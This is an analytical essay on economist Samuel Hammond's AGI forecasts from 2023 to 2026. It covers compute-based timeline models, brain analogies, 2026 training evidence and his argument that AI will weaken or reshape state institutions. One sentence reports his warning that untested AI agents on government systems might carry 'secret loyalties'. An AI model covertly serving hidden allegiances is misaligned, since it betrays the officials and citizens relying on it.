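# Samuel Hammond on AGI timelines and the coming regime change

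## What Samuel Hammond has said about AGI, 2023 to 2026

Samuel Hammond is a Canadian-born economist at the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank that tries to bring Silicon Valley and the federal government closer together. He also writes the blog Second Best. Since 2023 he has argued that human-level AI is near and that its arrival will change the institutions of the modern state. Khan notes in *Sam Hammond*, a podcast episode about Hammond's AI writing, that Hammond studied at Saint Mary's, Carleton and George Mason universities, held a research fellowship at the Mercatus Center, and directed poverty and welfare policy at the Niskanen Center. He was a senior economist at FAI in 2023 and its chief economist by 2025. In November 2026 he signed a post as its "SI Policy Director", with SI short for Super Intelligence.

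In *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast interview with the Center for Humane Technology, Hammond said his interest in institutions began when he stopped being a hard-line libertarian. From his reading of history, he concluded that property rights, the rule of law and religious freedom were recent constructions that strong states had in some cases made possible. Technologies such as the printing press had helped make those states strong. He reasoned that if technology shaped present institutions, we should expect another technological transition of that size to reshape them.

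Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is any AI that automates most human cognitive labour, regardless of how it works internally. Superintelligence usually means AI far beyond humans in every cognitive domain, though Hammond's use of the word has changed. He uses "regime change" to mean any replacement of one set of governing institutions by another, even in a single sector, as when Uber and Lyft displaced the commissions that licensed taxis.

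### 2023: a forecast with dates in it

In August and September 2023, Hammond published three essays under the title "AI and Leviathan", about how AI could upset the balance between state and society. He also wrote a year-by-year scenario that year. This work depended on where AI was heading, so he paused to defend his assumption about its direction in *Why AGI Is Closer than You Think* (2023), which the Foundation for American Innovation published on 22 September.

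Hammond thought AGI was tricky to define, so instead of asking when someone will develop it, he asked the more tractable question of when there will be enough computing power to "faithfully emulate human performance" on tasks that require general intelligence. An efficient imitation of a human would have human-level generality and would also transform the economy, so on this definition AGI and transformative AI arrive together.

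He judged that systems able to emulate humans on most tasks were "plausible this decade and probable within 15 years", which makes AGI possible before 2030 and likely by 2038. He gave no percentage for either judgment. Later in the essay he gave a range of 10 to 15 years, which he called conservative. The specific years he cited came from the Direct Approach, a forecasting model from the research group Epoch AI that had 2029 as its single most likely year for transformative AI and 2036 as its median.

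He was a little bolder in his first interview with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, where he said that "AGI could be this decade". The Cognitive Revolution reposted the interview at the end of 2023 as *AGI and Institutional Disruption*. He also said Washington was far from understanding this, and gave the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, telling Congress that something like AGI might arrive within the decade, and Senator Marsha Blackburn responding by asking about music royalties.

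In the same interview, Hammond's near date depended heavily on how he defined AGI. He expected the existing method, in which developers train large models on human data, to lead within the decade to systems that could in principle learn anything humans do "in context", meaning from examples given to the model while it is in use. He conceded that it was unclear how well models that produce text piece by piece could act autonomously, and that a trained model is frozen while a person keeps learning. Whether to call such a system AGI was, he said, a semantic question. The AI researcher Yann LeCun would not, because he reserves the term for something that learns a language from very few examples, as a child does. Hammond said this was why LeCun puts AGI decades away. Their disagreement was therefore partly about the term rather than about what machines would be able to do in 2030.

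Hammond also expected AGI to be put to use soon after it was invented. Older automation required firms to redesign a process around the machine, but a system that could watch someone work for an hour or two and then take over would fit into the existing process. He joked that AGI would probably arrive before the last fax machine disappeared.

### 2024 and 2025: acceleration, and a superintelligence nobody has to build

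Hammond's fullest statement of his views is *Ninety-five theses on AI*, published on Second Best in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's second interview with him, *Samuel Hammond on why AI Progress is Accelerating*, released on 22 August 2024, drew heavily on it. The theses fall into ten groups. In one, Hammond argues that AI progress is accelerating, not levelling off. In another, he argues that technological transitions cause regime changes. He wrote there that even in the best case, an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI speeds up its own improvement, would probably bring state collapse or regime change.

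He set a lower threshold for political trouble, however. He thought the rapid spread of agents with roughly human-level reasoning and planning would probably be enough to destabilise most existing American institutions. His political forecast therefore requires only AGI, or something slightly short of it, rather than superintelligence.

Hammond's position on superintelligence was more unusual. The sixth group of theses is headed "The AI wave is inevitable, superintelligence isn't", and one thesis in it calls building a unified superintelligence "an ideological goal, not a fait accompli". He told the Center for Humane Technology the following year that deep learning is a general-purpose technology, which people can use to forecast the weather or predict how proteins fold without building a single coherent agent that outclasses humans at everything. He saw a market for human-level agents that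 do routine office work but no big market for superintelligence, and he thought China was racing to build automated factories instead. In his view, the push for superintelligence came from the chief executives of a handful of companies, working in a Silicon Valley milieu that he called almost messianic. He thought that so few actors should in theory be able to coordinate, as states have over nuclear and biological weapons.

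The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*, went through the whole list and agreed with 71 of the 95 theses, but weakly disagreed with the one that calls a unified superintelligence an ideological goal. Mowshowitz accepted that superintelligence was no foregone conclusion and doubted that it was mainly an ideological project; on Mowshowitz's baseline view it would be extremely difficult to avoid entirely. Mowshowitz did strongly agree that the companies in front had a choice at the time, and asked how long that would stay true as the pressures on them mounted. It is a fair objection. Hammond's argument needs a stable gap between the agents that customers will pay for and the agents that only ideologues want, and nothing in it explains why competition would stop at the first kind. (The percentages in that reply, such as 85 percent on the previous year having been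 the slowest for AI progress for about five years to come, are Mowshowitz's own and not Hammond's.)

In the 2025 interview Hammond said of AGI, "I think we're quite near." He expected a transition as large as the one from the early printed Bible to the railways, but probably much faster. He gave no year or probability, and neither appears in the November 2026 announcement of FAI's new programme name, so his September 2023 wording remains the best guide to when he expects AGI.

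In 2023 Hammond stressed how easily a general system would slot into existing work. By 2025 he was stressing that existing law in fields such as healthcare, finance and education would slow AI's spread much more than any law about AI itself, and that government was falling behind business in adopting it. These positions are compatible, since the first concerns technical friction and the second legal friction, but someone who had read only the 2023 interview would expect a faster and more even rollout than Hammond did in 2025.

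### 2026: "Super Intelligence"

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, interviewed Hammond in February 2026 on whether liberal democracy can survive AGI. They mostly discussed institutions, including whether twentieth-century social democracy depends on twentieth-century technology, what happens when AI lets governments enforce existing laws more perfectly, and how falling transaction costs could favour private substitutes for government functions. The pace of AI was central again in *Fasten Your Bot-belts* (Wright, 2026), a conversation with Hammond recorded on 3 August. It covered "AI's accelerating acceleration" and whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, is a red line or a red herring.

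On 2 November 2026, Hammond published *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, which renamed the think tank's AI policy programme "Super Intelligence Policy". He defined Super Intelligence as "highly persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts along multiple dimensions", and added that they "may soon surpass humans in literally every cognitive domain". He wrote that frontier models already qualify "by any commonsense definition". He cited their ability to work in large teams for weeks at a time, operate arbitrary software tools, exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades, and make mathematical discoveries worthy of a Fields Medal in an afternoon for a few hundred dollars. He noted that chatbots struggled with basic arithmetic when FAI began the programme in April 2023.

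Hammond was talking about different things when he went from "not inevitable" in his 2024 theses to "already here" a little over two years later, so this was not a reversal.

| | Superintelligence in 2024 and 2025 | "Super Intelligence" in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | One coherent, unified system with agency and sentience | Persistent, goal-directed agents, able to work in large teams |
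| How far beyond humans | Vastly superior in every possible way | Better than experts along several dimensions, perhaps soon in every domain |
| Whether it exists | No, and it is a choice whether anyone builds it | Yes, in today's frontier models |

Hammond's definition of AGI has loosened. An agent that beats specialists at mathematics and finding software flaws, but is mediocre at a dozen other things, meets the 2026 wording. It would have been far from the "sky god" he worried about in 2025.

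Most of the difference between the two statements comes from the definition. His timeline probably also shortened somewhat, though this is harder to judge and he gave no year. The clause about surpassing humans in every cognitive domain comes close to the older meaning, and "may soon" is sooner than anything in the theses or the 2025 interview, where he left open whether anyone would build such a thing and did not discuss when. Hammond's reason was that AI was on the way to automating its own research, which he said had moved "true Super Intelligence" from speculation to a question of national readiness. The word "true" suggests that he still distinguished the two meanings.

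Hammond's new wording is hard to reconcile with one part of his older thesis. In 2025 he thought customers wanted human-level office agents and that few were asking for more. A year later he said frontier companies had built agents that outdo experts and might soon outdo everyone at everything, which is roughly the progression Mowshowitz had expected. The thesis can still hold if its emphasis is on "unified". Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that he expected powerful agents to spread through many hands, each doing more or less what its owner asked, rather than one AI taking over. Large teams of agents under different owners are broadly consistent with that expectation.

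Other views stayed the same. In 2023 Hammond argued that scale was the main barrier to AGI and that reaching it would not take radically new architectures. In 2026 he wrote that the underlying architecture had not changed much and that quantity alone had produced new qualities. In both 2024 and 2025 he wanted closer oversight of the leading AI laboratories and sweeping deregulation almost everywhere else.

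Hammond's emphasis on AI inside government has shifted. In his 2024 theses, he warned that extra layers of process and oversight on public-sector AI would raise the risk of systemic government failure. In the 2026 announcement, he warned instead that untested agents on government systems might carry "secret loyalties". The two warnings are compatible, since one can want government to adopt AI quickly after proper testing, but the second is absent from the 2024 theses on government. The announcement also does not mention regime change, though this is weak evidence of anything because the post is short and he had discussed the subject at length in February.

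### Where the new name came from

President Trump had adopted the term five weeks earlier. He signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that federal agencies were to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official documents and communications. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That put the deadline at the end of November, after Hammond had published his own definition. In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members, as Carter (2026)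 reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. FAI used "Super Intelligence" in the title of a 21 October newsletter article about a hotline between the United States and China, before it renamed anything.

FAI's name therefore came after the administration's, but there is no direct evidence that FAI meant to follow it. Hammond attributed the change to the progress of the technology and did not mention the order. However, a postscript likens the change to "the Gulf of America", another of Trump's renamings, so he almost certainly noticed the parallel.

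His usage also differs from the government's. The order replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", while Hammond kept "artificial intelligence" as the umbrella term, including chess engines and spam filters, and reserved "Super Intelligence" for frontier agents. He recommended that "this and any future presidential administration" likewise avoid grouping just any algorithm with frontier agents. Read strictly, this is advice against a blanket replacement, but he then offered readers a browser extension that changes every "AI" on the internet to "SI".

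## His argument that AGI is near: compute forecasts and the brain

In a September 2023 essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond uses computing power to estimate when AGI will arrive, because analysts can forecast how much computation a developer will be able to buy but not when a researcher will have the right idea. This method works only if more computation reliably produces better imitation of humans. Hammond bases his date on information theory and Epoch AI's Direct Approach, and uses a series of claims about the brain to argue that little besides more computation is still needed for AGI.

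### How to measure imitation

A language model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The standard score for these predictions is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words, and its score on the next token depends on the probability it gave to "chocolate". With logarithms to base 2, a probability of 1/8 scores 3 bits on that token, and a probability of 1/2 scores 1 bit.

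Cross-entropy is therefore the average number of bits it takes to encode real text using the model's predictions. Even a perfect predictor could not get it to zero, because the writer might have liked something else. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the report behind Epoch's forecast, split it into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human text and q is the model's. The entropy, H(p), is the unpredictability of the text itself. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q), is the extra loss from the model's errors, and it measures how easily a judge could tell the model's output from human text. Training cannot change H(p), so it can lower the loss only by lowering KL(p‖q).

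Hammond loosely describes cross-entropy as "the average number of bits required to tell two data streams apart". By that definition, minimising it would make a model easier to detect, but he goes on to say, correctly, that it does the opposite. The slip doesn't hurt his argument, since a judge does need more text as the excess cross-entropy shrinks.

### From a loss to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu convert loss into training compute with a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022:

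L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters in the model and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scale removes. The other two terms are the excess loss, which shrinks smoothly as the model and its training data grow. Each budget of arithmetic operations (FLOP) has a best split between N and D, and therefore a predicted excess.

They then ask how small the excess must be. They set the threshold by how much output a judge must examine to reliably tell the model from a human expert. Suppose a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognize a chess program. Few games last that long, so the program would pass as a grandmaster in almost any real game and is presumably about as good as one. This assumes that indistinguishability implies competence. For transformative AI, Epoch AI uses the length of a scientific paper, about 5,600 tokens, reasoning that a system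 able to write papers indistinguishable from real ones could probably automate much of science. Human judges are worse than ideal ones, so Epoch multiplies the length by a "slowdown factor", with a median guess of 53.

With Epoch's central values and a budget of 10^32 FLOP, the formula gives an excess of a little over 0.01 per token in natural-log units. An ideal judge would need about 150 tokens to be 90 percent sure, and a human about 8,000, somewhat longer than a typical paper. This is roughly consistent with the 10^32 FLOP that Hammond cites.

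The estimate is very uncertain because small changes in the required text length greatly change the required compute. Under this scaling law, ten times the compute lengthens the text that passes by only about 40 percent. Epoch took its range for the slowdown factor, about 10 to 290, from an internal poll rather than an experiment, and that range moves the compute requirement by almost five orders of magnitude in either direction. When Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tried other plausible inputs in Epoch's interactive tool, the median date moved decades later. The group also pointed out that Epoch's researchers found inconsistencies in the data behind the DeepMind scaling law when they tried to replicate it in 2024.

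Barnett and Besiroglu present the compute figure as an upper bound. A model that imitated people perfectly would be competent, but perfect imitation isn't necessary, since a Go program can play superbly without playing like a person. They expected that at some point it would be more efficient to reward a model directly for doing the task well. Epoch's interactive version allows for this by multiplying by five-sevenths the number of orders of magnitude between the estimated requirement and 10^25 FLOP, roughly the largest training run of the time. A requirement of 10^32 becomes 10^30. The upper bound is still soft because it depends on the scaling law holding far beyond the range in which anyone has tested it.

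To estimate when transformative AI would arrive, Epoch projected training spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency, then ran many simulations to see when the available compute would exceed the requirement. The median of 2036 is seven years later than the most likely year, 2029, because the distribution has a long right tail. In the simulations, spending can grow quickly for a while but slows as the cost of a single training run approaches a maximum share of world output. Algorithmic progress is also capped, so a simulation that has not met its requirement by then may not meet it for decades. The distribution has no matching left tail because transformative AI had not arrived by 2023. Until January 2024, Epoch's published distribution left out simulations in which transformative AI failed to arrive this century, so the 2036 median that Hammond quoted assumed it would arrive by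 2100.

Hammond's year-by-year scenario uses the earlier date, which is the peak of the distribution, though more than half the probability lay later. Epoch moved in his direction four weeks after his essay appeared, when it revised its assumptions about investment and algorithms. Its page now gives a median of 2029, with a 10 percent chance by 2025 and a 90 percent chance by 2084. Epoch warns that these outputs are not its authors' all-things-considered views. Hammond's word "conservative" suits an upper bound on compute better than a date based on guessed inputs.

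Hammond's own growth rates show why 2029 looked reasonable. He wrote that the compute used to train milestone models was growing 4.2-fold a year, and that algorithmic progress was doubling effective compute every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. "Effective compute" counts better algorithms as if they were extra operations. Together, the two rates multiply effective compute by about 10.6 a year. The table illustrates this growth, starting from GPT-4's release in March 2023 and a common outside estimate of 2×10^25 FLOP for its training, which OpenAI has not confirmed. Starting from 10^25 instead would add about four months to the first row.

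| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond's rates, requirement of 10^32 | 10.6-fold | 6.5 | Late 2029 |
| Training compute only doubles each year | 5.0-fold | 9.5 | Late 2032 |
| Training compute grows 4.2-fold, algorithms stand still | 4.2-fold | 10.7 | Late 2033 |
| Hammond's rates, requirement of 10^30 | 10.6-fold | 4.6 | Late 2027 |

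Halving the growth in training compute delays the forecast date for AGI by only three years. With growth this fast, changing any one rate moves the date fairly little, as long as the growth continues. But Hammond noted that if training compute grew 4.2-fold a year, deep learning would soon use all the compute in the world.

### What the brain arguments add

The forecast assumes that existing methods will keep working at much larger scale, and Hammond uses claims about the brain to support this assumption. Some of these claims show only that general intelligence is physically possible and perhaps simpler than it looks, not that it is close.

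His argument from the genome is of this weaker kind. Human DNA has 2.9 billion base pairs, which encode at most 725 megabytes, and he says as little as 8 percent of it is functional. That is far too little to specify an adult brain connection by connection, so the brain must grow and learn from fairly simple rules. This is a good reason to doubt that AGI needs a vast hand-built design. But a short program can take a very long time to find. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years, and Hammond says elsewhere in the essay that finding short programs takes brute search. He answers that developers can skip the search because human text and behaviour give them a "cheat code". If so, his case that AGI is near depends on the imitation argument, and the genome adds little to it.

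The comparison with chimpanzees bears more directly on the date. Hammond writes that humans and chimpanzees share 98.8 percent of their DNA and have virtually identical brain structures, except that the human brain is three times bigger, with an enlarged neocortex. If a threefold increase took primates from living in small groups to landing on the moon, an industry that quadruples its training compute every year could cross a similar gap quickly. However, this is a single comparison, and language and cumulative culture also separate the two species. Elephants have brains about three times the size of ours but have not developed comparable technology, so it clearly matters what gets bigger. Predicting a date also requires knowing how far along the scale the networks of 2023 were, which the comparison does not show.

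Hammond also cites a finding that a deep network of five to eight layers can approximate a single cortical neuron. He takes this as a sign that an artificial neocortex is within reach. The finding does suggest that a network can copy whatever a neuron does, but it also means that matching one biological neuron takes many artificial ones. Estimates of the brain's computing power based on its neuron count should therefore be higher, which pushes back the forecast date for AGI.

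The argument from "universality" matters most for timing. Artificial networks trained on natural data often develop feature detectors that resemble those neuroscientists find in brains, without being designed to. Hammond concludes that current methods are sufficient for modeling human cognition, even if inefficient. If he is right, the main thing missing is compute, and a compute forecast is the right way to estimate when AGI will arrive. But a network can detect edges and faces the way the brain does without being able to plan over months or keep learning on the job. Hammond tries to justify the broader comparison by arguing that both systems are under pressure to compress. He says a network that compresses human data well enough will approximate the programs the brain used to produce it, because if a shorter program existed "evolution would have found it". But evolution keeps whatever works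 and is reachable from what came before, which may not be the shortest program. Hammond himself makes a similar point when he attributes the brain's mix of architectures to "evolutionary path dependence".

Hammond's weakest argument concerns evolution's "hard steps", such as the origin of life, multicellular organisms and nervous systems. He reasons that since life arose about as early in the universe's history as it realistically could, these steps were easier than they look, and AGI probably is too. But any species able to ask how hard the steps were lives on a planet where they all succeeded, however low the odds. With trillions of planets available, as he says himself, even very improbable steps will succeed somewhere. We can therefore infer little from our own existence about how hard the steps were, and nothing about how long engineers will need to build AGI.

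### Objections to the route

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argued in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (2023) that economic growth depends on whatever is hardest to automate. If AI automates some tasks, the remaining ones become the bottleneck. They also stressed that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down. The first point is mostly about economic effects, and a defender of Hammond can reply that a system might match human cognition for years before the economy shows it. But Hammond had merged AGI with transformative AI by defining both through imitation, and he would have to separate them again to use that reply. Epoch's forecast has the same limit, since it estimates when there will be enough compute for an AI that would be transformative *if* widely deployed.

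The point about tacit skill challenges the imitation argument itself. A model that reproduces scientific papers perfectly has learned what finished research looks like, but papers leave out most of what happened in the laboratory. Hammond's best answer is that developers can collect other data, for instance by having a system watch people work. That is plausible, but the scaling law in Epoch's forecast came from internet text, and nobody had shown that it would hold for other kinds of data.

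Zvi Mowshowitz raised the opposite doubt in 2024, in response to Hammond's ninety-five theses. Hammond held that scaling language models would not produce superintelligence by itself, because minimising cross-entropy on human data converges on human-level intelligence. Mowshowitz was not convinced that imitation would stop at the level of an upper-range human. One good reason for this doubt is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A mathematician may spend months on a result and then state it in one line, and a model that reliably predicted the line would have to reach the result without those months of work. The mathematics of the Direct Approach also sets no ceiling, since it treats indistinguishability as evidence of *at least* human competence. But a real model stops far short of perfect prediction, so superhuman ability in the limit may never appear in practice.

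### The route compared with 2026

The least accurate prediction so far is about the size of training runs. Extending the first row of the table to December 2026 gives a run of about 4×10^27 FLOP. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 FLOP, about forty times less. Kaplan credited algorithmic progress with most of the recent growth in capabilities. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*. A commenter there points out that Kaplan wrote only "most", so Anthropic's largest models may have used more and the shortfall at the frontier may be smaller.

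Algorithms seem to have made up the difference. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year, compared with the 2.5-fold that Hammond assumed. As a rough check, sixfold annual growth from March 2023 to December 2026 would make a training run of 10^26 FLOP equivalent to about 8×10^28 effective FLOP. Hammond's rates give about 1.4×10^29, less than twice as much. The two figures are close partly by luck, because small errors compound over almost four years; at fourfold a year the result would be under 2×10^28. Still, the total is near what his rates implied, but he had the shares of hardware and algorithms badly wrong.

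OpenAI's pretraining data also pose a problem for the imitation route itself. In November 2026 Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so this loss is close to the quantity in Hammond's argument. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, saw little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. These findings call for some caution because OpenAI measured the loss on a small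 set of its own code.

Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Progress should have slowed in those years if it had come mainly from better imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeded, as in the second half of the tennis analogy. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly equal pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability, with much of the gain from reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports the same pattern in three Claude Sonnet models, whose losses were nearly identical but whose scores were 130, 133 and 140.

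How much credit reinforcement learning deserves is less certain. According to Epoch AI, developers were also giving models more computation per answer and having them write out their reasoning in the same months, so the effects are hard to separate. In Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, models with downloadable weights and equally good pretraining still improved about half as fast as the overall frontier, which leaves a large role for prediction. Since early 2026, the prediction loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster than before, so progress through prediction has picked up again.

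Hammond was therefore about right on the speed of progress, but partly for the wrong reason. He called emulation the most likely path and scale the primary barrier, and for more than two years the largest gains at OpenAI came from elsewhere. He identified the right exceptions to his main argument but gave them too little weight. In 2023 he quoted the tennis passage in full and said that new tricks and AI-assisted research could beat brute force, and in the 2024 theses he named reinforcement learning as a way past human-level reasoning.

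The 2026 figures also do not show that compute stopped mattering. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements do little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, so an efficiency gain can depend on scale. Developers also need compute for experiments and for running models, which the size of one training run does not include. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Fourfold annual growth is close to the rate Hammond applied to individual training runs, but it has described a company's whole compute budget much better.

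## His argument that AGI brings regime change: institutions and history

Hammond's forecast about government rests on an economic argument. He argues that AI makes information easier to obtain, that this changes which jobs the state is best placed to do, and that governments adapt too slowly to keep the jobs they have. He supports this with several historical cases, some much stronger than others.

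### How cheap information reaches the state

In the first essay of the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Hammond asks readers to imagine that everyone suddenly has cheap glasses that see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. The glasses would have some benefits, such as letting you notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time to treat it. But houses, clothes and locker rooms provide privacy only because people can't see through them, so they would stop providing it overnight.

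He describes three ways to respond. People can change their norms and get used to being seen. They can adapt their surroundings, with lead underwear and thicker walls. Or the state can ban the glasses and set up an inspectorate powerful enough to enforce the ban. Real societies mix these responses. He points out that after the September 11 attacks, the United States fortified its airports, passed the Patriot Act and got used to both. He rules out only a spontaneous agreement not to wear the glasses, because each person gains by wearing a pair whatever the others do.

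The glasses stand for AI, and Hammond thinks the comparison is almost literal. A neural network can already reconstruct the bodies in a room from how they disturb a WiFi signal, or recover typed text from the sound of the keys. These signals were always there, but reading them used to be impractical.

That cost matters to government because of an idea Hammond borrows from the economist Ronald Coase. Coase asked why firms exist when they could buy everything they need on the market. His answer was that finding a supplier, bargaining, checking the work and enforcing the contract all have costs. When these transaction costs are high, hiring and supervising staff is cheaper. In the second *AI and Leviathan* essay, Hammond argues that states exist for similar reasons. A factory owner and the neighbours could in principle negotiate a price for the factory's smoke, but bargaining among thousands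 of people would be impractical, so a government taxes the smoke instead. If AI agents could negotiate and check compliance for almost nothing, some of the reasons for having a public agency would disappear.

Coase's theory doesn't predict the direction of the change, though. Cheaper monitoring favours smaller organisations by making outside contractors easier to trust, but it also favours larger ones by making employees easier to supervise. Coase noted in 1937 that most inventions change both the cost of using the market and the cost of organising work within a firm, so their effect on firm size depends on which cost changes more. Hammond therefore needs further reasons to expect liberal governments to weaken.

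One reason is that companies and individuals adopt AI faster than agencies that have to follow procurement rules. Hammond told the Center for Humane Technology that most of the congressional offices he talked to regularly used ChatGPT, in violation of their own guidelines. Another reason is constitutional. If AI produced lie detectors that were 99.999 percent reliable, the Fifth Amendment would let a defendant refuse the test, but an employer could run it on a secret recording of someone's face. American law already forbids employers to compel a lie detector test, but Hammond thinks the ban becomes unenforceable once a camera can replace the polygraph. He therefore expects the most intrusive monitoring to move into private hands.

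Another problem is volume, because if everyone has an AI lawyer, everyone can sue. The courts would then face what Hammond calls a denial-of-service attack, a term for hackers overwhelming a website with requests, although in this case every request may be legitimate. He expects regulators to have the same problem.

A government in this position can clamp down and use the technology to watch everyone, which is Hammond's AI Leviathan, or it can lose functions one at a time to private organisations that perform them better, which he calls techno-feudalism. The third *AI and Leviathan* essay treats techno-feudalism as the default. His model is the airport, where travellers put up with face scanners and pat-downs because they want to board. As AI makes ordinary places riskier, he expects more of them to work like airports, including neighbourhoods and schools that admit only people who agree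 to their rules.

Hammond's argument doesn't depend on AI disobeying people. In one of his examples, a man sends an AI agent to harass his ex-girlfriend, and the agent does exactly what he asks. The argument would still hold if the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend, were completely solved. Solving it might even speed up the regime change, because people hand more work to agents they trust.

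### The historical evidence

Hammond starts by assuming that AI will destabilise governments at least as much as the printing press did. In his account, the output of English presses increased sharply in the early seventeenth century. Readers met new political and religious ideas, dissenters found each other, censorship collapsed, and the country fought a civil war and executed its king. He dates the collapse of press controls to 1643, but it came in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court of Star Chamber. Parliament brought licensing back in 1643. The earlier date supports his argument in one way, since it puts the flood of pamphlets before the war. But it also suggests that the political crisis freed the presses as much as the presses caused the crisis.

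The printing press is better evidence for the size of the coming change than for its speed. The Reformation began about seventy years after Gutenberg, and the English Civil War two centuries after. Hammond acknowledges the delay but expects the AI transition to be much faster. He may well be right, since software spreads faster than printing presses, but the history of printing can't support that claim. The outcome is also a problem for his argument, because by his own account printing ultimately helped consolidate the nation-state. That precedent suggests a period of disorder followed by stronger governments.

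His best evidence comes from American railways. Mastrorocco and Teso (2026), in *State Capacity as an Organizational Problem*, digitised 15,801 pages of federal staff registers from 1817 to 1905 and calculated the travel time between Washington and every county in each decade. They hypothesised that a government struggles to run offices it cannot inspect. For much of the century, department heads coped by appointing people they trusted personally, often friends, relatives or party loyalists, but the supply of such people was limited.

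Railways also make places richer, and a richer county might attract a tax office for that reason alone. So Mastrorocco and Teso compared counties that had similar local railway construction and similar gains in access to markets, but different changes in travel time to Washington. They also tested travel time to other large cities and found no effect on federal presence. They estimate that if travel times to Washington had never fallen, the share of counties with any federal presence in 1900 would have been 14.5 percentage points lower, or about a quarter less. The effect was especially strong for work that is hard to supervise, such as collecting taxes. Shorter travel times also reduced staff turnover and made colleagues in an office less likely to share a surname, which suggests that the government was relying less on family ties.

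The study leaves out the Post Office because of its size, so it describes the growth of the rest of the civilian government. Hammond quoted the earlier working paper by Mastrorocco and Teso, which also used the spread of the telegraph. The published version bases its causal estimates on railways alone.

This is good evidence that the difficulty of monitoring limits what a state can do. But here easier monitoring made the state larger, and Hammond predicts a "net weakening" of liberal governments relative to the rest of society. His reply is that the Constitution bars the government from using the most powerful new tools on its citizens, so private bodies will use them instead. I think he is right about citizens, but Mastrorocco and Teso studied how Washington supervised its own officials. The Fifth Amendment does little to stop an agency from using AI to check its employees' work. If easier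 monitoring still has the same effect, AI should make a large, centralised bureaucracy easier to run. Hammond concedes that regulators might use AI to micromanage things they could never see before. His forecast of weaker government therefore depends heavily on agencies adopting AI slowly, and a determined government could speed that up.

Ride-hailing is the closest match to what he predicts. Cities used to license taxis partly because a passenger on the kerb could not compare prices or judge the driver. Uber and Lyft took over pricing and quality control by putting prices and ratings on a phone, which removed much of the reason for the licence. Hammond estimates that the share of trips New Yorkers took by taxi fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years. More important, New York's Taxi and Limousine Commission survived and kept its authority over the platforms. It licenses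 Uber and Lyft drivers too, and in 2018 the city froze new licences for most of their cars and moved to set minimum pay.

Finally, the Arab Spring supports the claim that information technology can push states in opposite directions. Protesters organised on Facebook and brought down governments in Tunisia and Egypt, while China's leaders watched and tightened their control of the internet. It is less clear how much the technology mattered, since Jordan and Saudi Arabia had Facebook too and their monarchies survived. Hammond argues that the weaker states fell. This is plausible, but it can fit any outcome unless someone measures weakness beforehand.

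### Two ways out of the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier made the argument most carefully in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They build on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which liberty survives only while state and society are roughly equal in strength. A state that overpowers society is a "despotic Leviathan", and one too weak to keep order or provide services is an "absent Leviathan". They argue that AGI strengthens both state and society, so a country could leave the corridor in either direction. In 2023, Hammond had called the loss of state functions the default, but he, Bullock and Krier don't say which direction is more likely.

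Bullock and colleagues trace the effects through three channels:

- **Decisions inside agencies.** AI agents could take over work that needs judgment. The American tax authority's current software audits many low-income families partly because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.
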